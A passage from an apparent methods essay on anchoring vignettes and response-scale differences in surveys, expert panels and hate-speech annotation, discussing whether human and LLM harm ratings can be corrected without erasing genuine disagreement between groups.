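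The respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in government. All five lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks it is futile to vote for the opposition because the government is certain to win, and Toshiro's local leaders have told him that industry comes first. Moses cannot vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". King and colleagues recoded each respondent's own answer according to where it fell among that person's ratings of the vignettes, and Mexico then ranked above China. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

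The team's statistical model, CHOPIT, gave the same answer and located the source of the error. Ordered probit put the Chinese respondents 0.67 above the Mexicans after controlling for age, sex and education, on a scale where random error has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error was only 0.08, so a researcher would have been very confident in the wrong conclusion. CHOPIT put the Chinese respondents 0.36 below the Mexicans, and their lowest threshold, between "no say at all" and "little say", 1.06 lower. The Chinese respondents had less say, but they needed much less of it to choose "little say". A level 0.36 lower measured against a threshold 1.06 lower gives a net difference of 0.70, close to the 0.67 from ordered probit.

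King and colleagues acknowledge that they had no "gold standard" for political efficacy, the survey term for how much say people have. They relied on known political facts about two countries, which agree with the changed ranking but show only the direction of the difference. They had nothing comparable for checking the 0.36 or the 40%, so a correction several times too strong would have passed the same test. Someone comparing human and LLM harm ratings would rarely have a fact as helpful as the Mexican election.

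### A check against an eye chart

Health surveys offer a better test, because people's answers about their health can be badly wrong and doctors can sometimes measure their actual health. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, which has the highest life expectancy and literacy of any Indian state but also the most reported illness. People in Bihar, where life expectancy is low and medical facilities are poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Taken literally, these answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three.

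To test the correction, King and colleagues used surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Respondents said how much difficulty they had recognising an acquaintance across a road. A random half also rated vignettes, such as one about Angela, who needs glasses to read newsprint but can recognise faces from 10 metres away. A random half took an eye-chart test, scored as the distance in metres at which someone with normal sight would see as poorly as the respondent does at 6 metres. Higher numbers mean worse sight in every row of the table, but the eye-chart scores are in different units from the rest.

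| Measure of poor sight | Slovakia | China | Slovakia minus China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye chart | 8.0 | 10.8 | −2.8 |
| Ordered probit, without vignettes | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| CHOPIT, with vignettes | 0.29 | 0.75 | −0.46 |

The eye chart showed that the Chinese respondents had worse sight than the Slovaks. This difference appeared in the two groups' self-ratings only after correction with the vignettes, because the Slovaks held their own sight to a higher standard. The match with the eye chart is evidence that the correction made the ratings more accurate, since an eye-chart reading does not depend on what anyone means by "mild" or "severe" difficulty.

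This is still only one comparison between two national averages. Because the eye chart and the corrected ratings use different units, the chart can confirm the direction of the corrected difference but not its size. The averages don't show whether the correction ranked individual respondents more accurately, as a harm study would need it to do when correcting the scores of individual texts. Objective tests can also be poor benchmarks. In preliminary work on other health outcomes, King and colleagues found that some versions of the measured tests contained more error than the uncorrected answers.

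### Experts who place political parties

Expert panels resemble harm grading more closely than surveys about people's own sight or political influence do. Bakker and colleagues used three invented parties with different economic policies to link countries in the 2010 Chapel Hill survey. Party B wanted steeply progressive taxes and active regulation. Party A accepted a social safety net but preferred spending cuts to new taxes. Party C wanted minimal regulation, low taxes and the privatisation of many government operations. Nearly 89% of the experts placed the parties in the intended left-to-right order (B, A, C), and about another 10% made only one error. The Greek experts on average gave A and C the same position, so Bakker and colleagues left Greece out.

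The correction changed very little. In most countries, the corrected and uncorrected rankings of the parties had a correlation of at least 0.90, and the lowest was 0.81. But these are rankings within countries, which would not change if all of a country's experts used the scale differently in the same way. If every Swedish expert placed every party one point too far left, the order of the Swedish parties would stay the same, but comparisons with British parties would be wrong. *Anchoring the Experts*, which uses the same wave of the survey, reports limited differences between countries in how experts placed the invented parties, and a strikingly consistent order.

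Bakker and colleagues also found that their corrected positions correlated at 0.85 with the positions voters assigned to the parties and at 0.51 with positions derived from party manifestos. These correlations show consistency between methods, but neither source is a reliable record of the truth. Voters may use the scale in the same way as their country's experts, and parties write manifestos for strategic reasons. *Anchoring the Experts* warns that even a high correlation with other measures does not rule out bias linked to an expert's country.

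Because the correction made so little difference, Bakker and colleagues argue that researchers can also compare party positions across countries in earlier waves of the survey, which had no vignettes. Similarly, if people and models in a harm study rated a well-chosen set of vignettes nearly the same, the researcher would have some reason to leave the target ratings uncorrected.

De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, extended the work to 434 parties in 48 countries, adding Latin America, the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel. They kept 666 of the 735 experts. Most of the others had not rated the vignettes, and only eight had put them in the wrong order. Their model again estimated a shift and a stretch for each expert, and they chose a version that did not pull these estimates towards a common average, to give any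 differences the best chance of showing.

Experts' placements of parties showed small regional patterns. North American experts placed parties 0.14 too far left on average, and Latin American experts placed them 0.09 too far right. This gap of 0.23 is more than a quarter of the party positions' standard deviation of 0.81. Israeli experts exaggerated the distances between parties by about 17%, while AustralAustralian experts understated them by about 5%. The corrected positions still correlated with the uncorrected ones at 0.992. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correction moved parties by 0.022 on average and by 0.099 at most.

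The correlation can be that high despite a regional bias because the parties differ so much. The bias wouldn't matter for many purposes, but it could for a developer who uses a fixed cut-off. A shift of 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to about 0.4 of a point on a harm scale from 1 to 5, enough to move some texts across the cut-off. Economic left and right is also a favourable case for consistent ratings, because political scientists have used the concept for decades and the survey's respondents study parties for a living. The small differences among these experts are therefore weak evidence that differences between people and LLM judges will be equally small.

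The study does not test accuracy either, because it defines a party's true position as the average placement after the model removes each expert's shift and stretch. It also does not separate scale use from real disagreement. The American experts placed the invented centre party, which favours welfare policies within a market economy, further left than experts elsewhere did. The correction therefore moves the Democratic Party to the right, whether or not the American experts thought such a programme was more left-wing. That may be harmless when the aim is one agreed map of parties, but it would be a problem in a harm study.

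### V-Dem and political killings

V-Dem, whose experts rate countries year by year, comes closest to harm grading in its subject matter. Its scale for freedom from political killings has a description for each number:

- 0: killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite or approve them.
- 1: killings are frequent, and top leaders are not actively working to prevent them.
- 2: killings are occasional, and top leaders typically do not incite or approve them.
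- 3: there are a few isolated killings, which top leaders do not incite or approve.
- 4: there are no political killings.

These descriptions are more specific than the labels on many harm scales, but Pemstein and colleagues still expect some experts to apply them more strictly than others. They argue that five experts who all answer 3 may disagree about how well the authorities respect people's lives.

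V-Dem has also tried to put experts' ratings on a common scale by asking some experts to rate more than one real country. Some rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several additional countries for a single year. But few experts know enough about more than a handful of countries, and many are unwilling to rate any country but their own. V-Dem has therefore included vignettes in every survey round since 2016. These describe an imaginary country in an unspecified year, so rating them requires no special knowledge.

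The writers aimed each vignette at the boundary between two categories, because a case near a boundary shows most about where a rater places it. For a question with five categories, and so four boundaries, the model's evenly spaced starting estimates would be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The wide spread matters because experts often use only part of the scale for real cases. An expert who rates a peaceful country may answer 4 for every year since 1945, which shows almost nothing about where that expert would place the boundary between 1 and 2. The same problem arises when a harm rater has a batch of mostly harmless texts, and a few vignettes about serious harm would help to solve it.

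Experts can decline to rate the vignettes, but often close to 80% of returning experts have responded. Some of the original experts left before V-Dem introduced vignettes, so their thresholds have to be estimated from other evidence. The project reviews the vignettes after each update and writes new ones for questions on which experts put them in very inconsistent orders. In the 2018 update it replaced about 20% of the worst-performing vignettes. This is sensible, but it makes the remaining vignettes weaker evidence that experts see such cases alike, because removing the vignettes whose order experts dispute makes the rest look more consistent whether or not the experts agree about political killings in general.

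V-Dem's historical data offer an unusually direct way to check whether vignettes are enough to correct ratings. The data go back to 1789 for 91 countries, usually with only one expert per country for the years before 1900. These historical experts had to rate vignettes, and most also rated the years from 1900 to 1920, which V-Dem's other experts had rated too. Many of them gave higher scores than the other experts for the same country in the same years. Pemstein and colleagues think the historical experts had lower standards because most countries had worse records before 1900, so a middling record looked good by comparison.

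In principle, the vignettes should have revealed those lower standards and allowed the model to correct for them. Pemstein and colleagues say that this would be ideal but that the data are too sparse. They therefore also adjust the model's starting estimates for historical ratings by the average difference between the two groups' ratings of real cases in the years both groups rated. They warn that some of the difference may remain.

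A similar problem arose when new experts replaced old ones and rated only recent years. V-Dem now asks newcomers to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their recent ratings have since come closer to those of experts who covered the whole period. This gain in consistency came from rating real cases rather than vignettes. V-Dem cannot easily test accuracy, because many governments conceal political killings and no complete count exists to compare the scores with.

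### How much there is to correct

Before correcting anything, a researcher can use vignettes to find out whether groups differ enough to make correction worthwhile. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, propose a single number for this. They divide the variation in vignette ratings into a part due to the vignettes, a part due to the raters' countries, and a part due to countries rating particular vignettes differently. Ignoring the differences between individuals within a country, the country share is

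(σ²꜀ + σ²꜀ᵥ) / (σ²ᵥ + σ²꜀ + σ²꜀ᵥ),

where σ²ᵥ is the variance between vignettes, σ²꜀ the variance between countries, and σ²꜀ᵥ the variance from particular combinations of the two. A share near 0 means that ratings depend almost entirely on which vignette people are reading. A share near 1 means that they depend mostly on where the raters live.

Lin and Lee calculated the share for their own survey and for five earlier datasets.

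| What people rated | Country share |
|---|---|
| Political efficacy, China and Mexico | 0.903 |
| Own left–right position, voters in nine European countries | 0.112 |
| Political interest, first study | 0.069 |
| Democracy, African countries | 0.054 |
| Political interest, second study | 0.033 |
| Parties' left–right positions, Chapel Hill experts | 0.011 |

The China and Mexico survey is an extreme case on this measure. Studies that cite it as the standard example of what vignettes can do may therefore lead readers to overestimate how much correction other ratings need.

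The share also depends on how far apart the vignettes are, which makes the rows harder to compare. Alison, Imelda, Jane, Toshiro and Moses all lack clean water, and CHOPIT placed them close together, between 0.62 and 1.28, with a variance of about 0.08. Two countries whose thresholds differ by 1.06 have a variance of about 0.56. Counting only these two sources of variation, the country share would be 0.56/(0.56 + 0.08), or 0.88, close to the published 0.903. If the vignettes had been three times as far apart, their variance would have been nine times as large, and the share would have fallen to about 0.44 with no change in how anyone used the scale. The Chapel Hill vignettes run from steeply progressive taxes to minimal government, so some of the difference between 0.903 and 0.011 probably comes from the choice of vignettes.

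For a panel of people and models, the researcher could calculate the share of variation that lies between groups of raters instead of between countries. It would make more sense to treat each model as a separate group than to use only two groups, people and models, because a variance estimated from two groups is very imprecise.

In their own survey, Lin and Lee asked roughly 2,000 people in each of nine countries to rate three invented parties on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 and then place themselves on it. The parties differed on regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity, and respondents saw them first so that they would think of left and right in those terms. The low figure of 0.112 therefore applies to people who have just read what the researchers mean by left and right. Voters who answer without that preparation might be harder to compare.

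Hungary and Poland stood out from the other seven countries. Lin and Lee had included them as a test, because earlier research suggested that left and right have different meanings in eastern and western Europe. The diagnosis detected the expected difference, but the correction does not account for differences in meaning. Left-wing parties in post-communist countries often lean conservative on the economy, so a Polish respondent might find it odd to see high taxes and support for cultural diversity in the same "left-wing" party. When the country share is high, it is better to find out why the group differs than to simply correct its ratings.

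People within a single country also use response scales differently. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) reports three nationally representative surveys of Qatari citizens from 2013 to 2015, covering economic well-being and political efficacy. Qataris are an unusually homogeneous population, yet age, sex, education and social class all predicted how they used the answer categories. The paper concludes that ignoring these differences leads to misleading results. That conclusion assumes the corrected answers are right, so this is again evidence that correction changes conclusions, not that it makes them more accurate. The surveys do suggest that a study shouldn't give all its human raters the same thresholds merely because they live in the same country.

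### Students' ratings and personality scales

The largest body of data comes from schools. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) analysed the answers of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions to the 2012 round of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The students rated their teachers' support and classroom management, so they were judging someone else, as harm raters do. The vignettes for support described mathematics teachers who differed in how often they set homework and whether they returned the answers before examinations. Students said how far they agreed that each teacher was "concerned about students' learning".

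The correction changed the ranking of countries considerably, and Asian countries moved to the top for teacher support. The corrected answers also tended to be more statistically comparable, meaning that the questions on each scale related to the underlying quality more similarly across countries. Both scales became more positively related to mathematics achievement. He and colleagues take this as an improvement, since earlier research links good teaching to better results.

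The field trial for the same survey showed an even more dramatic change, according to He and colleagues. Before the correction, students who reported more confidence and motivation in mathematics scored slightly higher than others in their own country, but countries with more confident and motivated students had lower scores. After the vignette correction, both relationships were positive. Students in high-achieving countries may demand more of themselves before they agree that they are good at mathematics, and the method's supporters hope to correct for this kind of difference.

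Mathematics scores come from a test, so they do not depend on how students use the answer categories. But they do not measure how supportive a teacher is, and correcting the support ratings could strengthen their link with mathematics scores for reasons other than greater accuracy. He and colleagues found that students who put the vignettes in the wrong order tended to have lower mathematics scores and come from poorer families. When a wrong order produces a range of corrected values, some researchers use the lowest. If higher values mean more support, this rule would lower the corrected scores of weaker students in particular, which would strengthen the link between support and achievement even if the correction added no information about their teachers.

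Personality researchers often use another standard, reliability, which is how closely answers to questions about the same trait agree. Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, studied 423 young people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines, who answered 44 questions about five broad traits. Each trait had three vignettes. For conscientiousness, Sophia is careless, Jacob is reliable but easily distracted, and Emma keeps working until every task is finished. After correction, answers about the same trait agreed more closely, and the five traits were more distinct from one another.

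Both improvements could come partly from the arithmetic. The correction uses the same three vignette ratings for every question about a trait, so any error in those ratings moves all the answers together. Suppose two answers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the researcher subtracts from both a vignette rating that also has a variance of 1 but is pure noise. The variance of each answer rises to 2 and their covariance rises from 0.3 to 1.3, so their correlation becomes 1.3/2, or 0.65, even though the subtraction has added only noise. Separate noise for each trait would also make the traits look more distinct. Weiss and Roberts ranked answers among the vignettes instead of subtracting, but their corrected answers share the vignette ratings in the same way.

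The Rwandans' vignette ratings showed signs of noise. Depending on the trait, 26% to 66% of them put all three vignettes in the intended order without ties, and 23% reversed at least part of the order for openness. A harm study could make the same mistake if it corrected all of a rater's scores with a few vignettes and then cited the higher agreement among those scores as proof that the correction worked.

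A link to something outside the personality questionnaire is harder to create by accident. Weiss and Roberts predicted that corrected scores would be more strongly related to life satisfaction and to counterproductive behaviour, such as embarrassing someone at work. But the links with life satisfaction hardly changed, and those with counterproductive behaviour became noticeably weaker. Respondents reported their own behaviour too, so the correction might have weakened those links by removing a habit of answering that affected both measures, or it might have added noise.

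The earlier personality studies that Weiss and Roberts review had mixed results. Vignettes increased the reliability of two scales among 8,582 Brazilian students. In a comparison of 21 countries, Mõttus and colleagues found that cultural differences in scale use had little effect on ratings of conscientiousness, and concluded that correction was unnecessary. Weiss and Roberts object that the national samples were small and some of the vignettes too abstract. A third study, of 3,560 university students in 16 countries, found that the vignettes did not work the same way everywhere. Vignettes were still the only method in that study that increased reliability, but given the arithmetic above, this result is less impressive than it first appears.

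## The view that groups disagree about the harm itself

In the China and Mexico survey, the misleading gap between the two groups came from how they used the scale. Researchers who study disagreement in hate-speech data often presume instead that people with different identities and beliefs see different amounts of harm in the same text. If they are right, adjusting one group's ratings to match everyone else's would create false agreement and erase the group's actual views.

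Much of this work builds on *Annotators with Attitudes*. In its main study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords not aimed at anyone. The researchers didn't define toxicity because they wanted the raters' own opinions. Afterwards, they asked the raters about their beliefs. The table gives some of the correlations for the anti-Black posts.

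| Rater's attitude | Correlation with "offensive" rating | Correlation with "racist" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |

Race mattered less. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, found weaker links in the same direction for racist beliefs and for belief in the harm of hate speech.

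The strongest predictor is a belief about the subject of the posts. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists has a reason to see little harm in a post asking for a white history month, but it is less clear why they would avoid high numbers in general. Support for unrestricted speech is more ambiguous because it could reflect a difference in thresholds. A person could accept that a post hurts people and still set a high bar for calling it offensive.

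Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts lower than liberals did and the posts in African American English higher. Uniform leniency cannot explain both differences, but a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale can. The dialect posts were everyday remarks about things like trainers and flowers. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale would rate such mild posts higher than other people do, and serious posts lower.

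### What thresholds cannot do

A stricter test looks at the order in which each group puts the items. Suppose that all raters see the same harm θ in a text, apart from a random error *e*. On a scale from 0 to 3, the rating is the number of thresholds that θ + *e* exceeds, so a rater's average rating is

P(θ + *e* > τ₁) + P(θ + *e* > τ₂) + P(θ + *e* > τ₃).

All three probabilities and their sum rise with θ, wherever the thresholds are. So if one group rates text X above text Y on average, any other group that sees the same harm in each text must rate X at least as high as Y on average. Lenient raters will shift the ratings and cautious ones will squeeze them together, but neither can reverse the order. These invented averages, on a scale of 1 to 5, show the difference.

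| Group | Racist joke | Harmless post with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Lenient group | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Group that avoids the ends of the scale | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Group that sees the harm differently | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The third group rates one text lower and the other higher than the comparison group does, which is also how conservatives differed from liberals. Only the fourth group reverses the order of the two texts. The conservatives in *Annotators with Attitudes* would pass this test only if they rated the dialect posts above the anti-Black ones on average. Separate correlations for each kind of post cannot show whether they did.

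If two raters rank a pair of texts in opposite orders, that is evidence against the view that they differ only in their thresholds. A shared order doesn't support that view, because raters can disagree about how harmful texts are and still rank them the same way. For example, Ben sees every text as two points milder than Ana does, but they rank the texts in the same order.

Reversals can also arise by chance, when few people rate two texts with similar harm levels, or from ambiguity. Suppose that text X has a harm level of 5 and readers' perceptions have a standard deviation of 1, while Y has a level of 4 but is so unclear that the standard deviation is 3. A group with a threshold of 4.5 would flag X 69% of the time and Y 43%. A group with a threshold of 7 would flag X 2% of the time and Y 16%. The order reverses even though both groups perceive the texts the same way.

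The test also assumes that each rater uses the same thresholds for every item. If someone has a higher threshold for calling a racist post harmful than for calling a vulgar one harmful, the order could change with no difference in perceived harm. It is not very clear, though, how a higher threshold for racism differs from a view that racism does less harm.

### Rankings across countries

The clearest reversals come from Jiang and colleagues' survey of eight countries. Each participant imagined seeing 33 kinds of harmful content on Facebook, drawn at random from a list of 66. For each kind, they named the fine they would give the person who posted it and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content.

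Jiang and colleagues then rescaled each participant's amounts so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-vignette correction, but the participant's own mildest and worst cases replace the vignettes. This rescaling removes much of the difference in shift and stretch between participants, but a large disagreement remained. No two countries produced the same ranking. The correlation between rankings ran from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. The sale of marijuana ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia and low in Brazil and the United States. For both the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest rankings were 45 places apart.

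Each kind of content had only about 100 ratings per country, so chance must account for some of the movement. But the samples were about the same size everywhere, so chance alone should have lowered all the correlations by similar amounts. It does not easily explain why one pair of countries reached 0.89 and another only 0.63. The survey's seven translations might have introduced differences in meaning, and a fine reflects ideas about punishment as well as harm. Even so, this is good evidence that people in different countries disagree about which content is worse.

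The geo-cultural study by Saakyan and colleagues includes the same survey, under the name Severity, but gives a very different impression of it. They sorted countries into four quadrants by whether people's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. An item is "culturally sensitive" if most raters in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe and most raters in the others would not. By this measure, 10.9% to 13.9% of the items were sensitive in four large datasets of comments, chatbot conversations and generated images, compared with 3.0% in Severity, or two items out of 66.

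The countries may still have disagreed despite the low figure. The measure counts only items that fall on different sides of the cut-off between safe and unsafe, and an item can move many places in a ranking without crossing it. At the study's usual cut-off, all 66 kinds of content counted as unsafe, so Saakyan and colleagues had to raise it for this dataset.

A figure of 10% also does not show that groups disagree about harm, since groups that agree about an item's harm could still place it on different sides of the line if their thresholds differ.

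The breakdown by quadrant is more useful than the total. If the groups differed only in their thresholds, only the strictest group could be alone in calling an item unsafe. In DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, one quadrant alone flagged 107 conversations and the other alone flagged 23. If one conversation is drawn from the 107 and one from the 23, the two groups rank the pair in opposite orders. In D3, a collection of online comments, each of the four quadrants flagged some comments that no other quadrant did (126, 12, 289 and 58).

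Some of these reversals are probably noise. Saakyan and colleagues flag an item when the estimated probability that one quadrant disagrees with the others is above 0.5. If both groups were evenly split on a conversation, this rule would flag each group about 15% of the time by chance, so about 150 such conversations could produce the 23. At a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the share of sensitive items across the datasets falls to about 3%. Still, the raters in two quadrants split completely over a comment that asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant called it offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did.

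### Members of the targeted group

Members of the group that a post attacks may know things about its effects that others do not. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, among them Black people, Muslims and women. One language model had written the original posts, and another had added a surrounding conversation to many of them. Three members of the targeted group and three other people rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. For 27.5% of the posts, the two panels disagreed about whether the post was toxic.

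Outsiders gave higher ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings than members to posts about Asians. Because the members are different people for each target, differences in threshold could explain this change in direction even if everyone saw the same harm. This would happen if Asian raters had low thresholds and Black raters had high ones. A proper test of whether groups disagree about the harm itself would have the same Asian raters rate posts about Asians and posts about women, and compare the order of their ratings with other people's.

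Two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts, so not all of the 27.5% reflects group membership. Because the question was about toxicity to the targeted group, the outsiders were partly predicting how other people would feel. When an outsider overestimates the harm to women, the disagreement is closer to a factual mistake than to a difference in values.

Suvarna and colleagues propose using members' ratings as the gold standard for detecting toxicity, but this is harder when members disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of a targeted community have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. They asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about 100 texts for each of three slurs. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give),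 was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

Low agreement can result from different thresholds alone. If one annotator reports 80 of 100 texts as hate speech and a more lenient one reports 20 of those same 80, they agree on only 40 texts and alpha is about −0.2, even if they see identical harm in every text. A pair of texts would be evidence of different perceptions if one annotator reported only the first text and another reported only the second.

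The annotators also said whether they would report a text if its author belonged to the community and whether they would if the author did not, and for some texts the answer changed. The annotator, the words and the scale were the same in both cases, so the harm that annotators saw probably depended on who was speaking. Two annotators who imagine different authors could therefore perceive different harm in the same post. Only 21 people completed the task, and they probably knew a lot about AI, since Chance and colleagues recruited them through organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. The researchers do not claim that the sample represents the communities, but the results are a reason not to assume that all members of a group share one set of thresholds or one view of harm.

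### Opposite ratings for the same answer

Raters can disagree by the full width of the scale. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), Arabic speakers from five regions rated six models' answers to 1,623 sensitive questions on subjects such as religion, gender and politics. Three people rated each of the 9,738 answers from 1 (strongly culturally inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5.

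That result shows only that at least 50 of the 9,738 answers, or about 0.5%, received both a 1 and a 5. Altinisik and colleagues chose the 50 answers with the highest standard deviation among their three ratings. Any set of three ratings that includes both a 1 and a 5 has a standard deviation of at least 2.0, and any other set has at most 1.73, so answers with both extremes were chosen first.

The written reasons are better evidence, because all raters had to justify their scores. In almost all of the 50 cases, the raters on both sides gave a coherent reason. Most often they disagreed about whether a good answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance or give an even-handed account. Different thresholds alone could hardly explain these disagreements. If two raters see the same quality in an answer and one rates it 1 and the other 5, all of the second rater's thresholds lie below the first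 rater's lowest. Random error aside, the second rater would then give a 5 to every answer that the first rated 2 or higher. Across the whole dataset, 74% of pairs of ratings were within one point, so raters whose thresholds differ that much cannot be common.

The study measured cultural appropriateness, not harm, and its questions came largely from conversations that users had flagged as culturally misaligned. It also points to a kind of disagreement that vignettes are not designed to correct. A rater who wants a firm stance and one who wants balance are applying different standards to the same question, so shifting or stretching their ratings would not reconcile them. For example, Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, an Arabic-centred model, had almost the same low average, 3.84 and 3.83, but raters mostly faulted Gemini for secular framing and Fanar for errors such as misquoted verses. People who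 care more about framing than accuracy would rank the two models' answers differently from people with the opposite priorities.

### Evidence that groups matter less

Some recent results seem to suggest that rater characteristics explain little. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language with regressions that included rater characteristics, hundreds of text features, and combinations of the two. Their method pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In two datasets, POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no rater characteristic, such as age, gender or race, remained as an effect on its own. Most of the remaining effects were text features, such as the number of hateful words.

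A simpler analysis by Maurer and colleagues suggests that effects of raters' identity are missing in POPQUORN because the dataset has too few raters, so their absence doesn't show that only a post's wording matters. They repeated an earlier regression on raters' characteristics, without any text features, and then added a separate baseline for each rater. Every significant effect lost its significance, though the estimates barely moved. Black raters scored posts 0.18 higher than the reference group before the change and 0.19 higher after it, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The earlier analysis had in effect treated about 13,000 ratings as independent, when they came from only 262 people. The data are too thin to establish a group difference of this size or rule one out.

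A rater's baseline is their average tendency to give high or low ratings, so it reflects both how lenient they are and how much harm they perceive. The baselines still suggest that individuals within any demographic group differ a good deal.

Several combinations of rater and text did survive. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, which could be a difference in stretch, with older raters using more of the scale. In D3CODE, the collection of comments that Saakyan and colleagues call D3, women tended to give higher ratings to texts with slurs related to prostitution. That result is harder to explain by stretch and suggests a reaction to that particular content. These combinations are what one would expect if groups disagreed about harm, though few recur across datasets.

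The best evidence for a shared order comes from American politics. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, showed 3,357 people descriptions of hateful posts and asked whether they would remove them. The researchers randomly varied the target, the poster, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to remove posts against Black people and Jews than posts against white people, and more likely to remove posts with more severe language. Democrats removed almost every kind of post more often than Republicans did, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. The main exception to the shared order was speech against Palestinians, which Democrats but not Republicans removed more often than speech against white people.

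A higher threshold for removal among Republicans would explain most of this pattern, and so would a tendency to see less harm in all the posts. The outcome was also a removal decision, which depends on views about free speech as well as harm. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (2023) suggests that the parties can differ more about removal than about harm. Democrats were 35 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say a false headline should be removed (69% against 34%), but only 22 points more likely to say they would report it as harmful (49% against 27%). A study that uses removal decisions to measure harm may therefore exaggerate the disagreement.

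Together, the studies support the claim that groups disagree about harm for some content, especially across countries. But many of the gaps that researchers cite, including the change of direction in ModelCitizens, could also occur if people saw the same harm and had different thresholds, so the studies do not support treating every gap as disagreement.

### Correcting the scale without assuming agreement

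Correcting ratings can preserve disagreement between groups. Shifting a rater's ratings or stretching them by a positive factor keeps them in the same order, so two groups that rank texts in opposite orders will still do so after the correction. The disagreement may be lost if a method then estimates a single harm level for each text.

Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, the 1977 method behind the European party comparisons, is one of these. *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a correction for DIF in estimates of where parties and candidates stand. The method gives each rater a shift *a*ᵣ and a stretch *w*ᵣ but, like V-Dem's model, gives each item only one level θᵢ. It chooses the values that minimize the overall error. If Ben sees every text as milder than other raters do, his shift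 accounts for the difference, but if he sees only one text as milder, the model counts that difference as an error.

Jessee (2020), in *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, set out to measure what each person thinks of a politician, so he could not assume that everyone thinks the same. His model uses vignettes to estimate scale use and lets perceptions of the real politicians differ. With *z* for vignette ratings and *y* for target ratings, the vignettes keep a common θⱼ, while the targets get a level for each rater:

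vignettes: *a*ᵣ + *w*ᵣ*z*ⱼᵣ = θⱼ + *e*ⱼᵣ

targets: *a*ᵣ + *w*ᵣ*y*ᵢᵣ = θᵢᵣ + *e*ᵢᵣ.

The only change to the model is the extra subscript on θᵢᵣ, which lets raters perceive the same item differently. This is possible only because all raters are assumed to perceive the vignettes the same way. If those perceptions could vary too, any shift and stretch would fit a rater's numbers perfectly, and the data could not determine either.

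In the earlier example, two people and an LLM judge rated a mild vignette, a serious vignette and the target. Person A gave them 2, 4 and 3, Person B gave 1, 3 and 3, and the model gave 3, 5 and 4. Aldrich–McKelvey scaling treats the vignettes and the target alike, estimating one level for each that all raters share. On a scale where the mild vignette is 0 and the serious one is 1, it puts the target at 0.65 for everyone and counts Person B's different view as error. If the vignettes alone set each rater's shift and stretch, the correction removes the differences in scale use but keeps the disagreement, placing the target at 0.5 for Person A and the model and at 1.0 for Person B.

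Work on political scaling continues to separate these sources. Bølstad (2020), in *Capturing Rationalization Bias and Differential Item Functioning*, adds a term for rationalization bias, people's tendency to place politicians they like closer to themselves and those they dislike further away. Harm raters might similarly give lower ratings to posts from their own side. Binding, Koedam and Steenbergen (2023), in *The comparative meaning of political space*, point out that DIF in party positions may come from measurement problems or from substantive differences. Detecting DIF statistically is therefore not by itself a reason to remove it.

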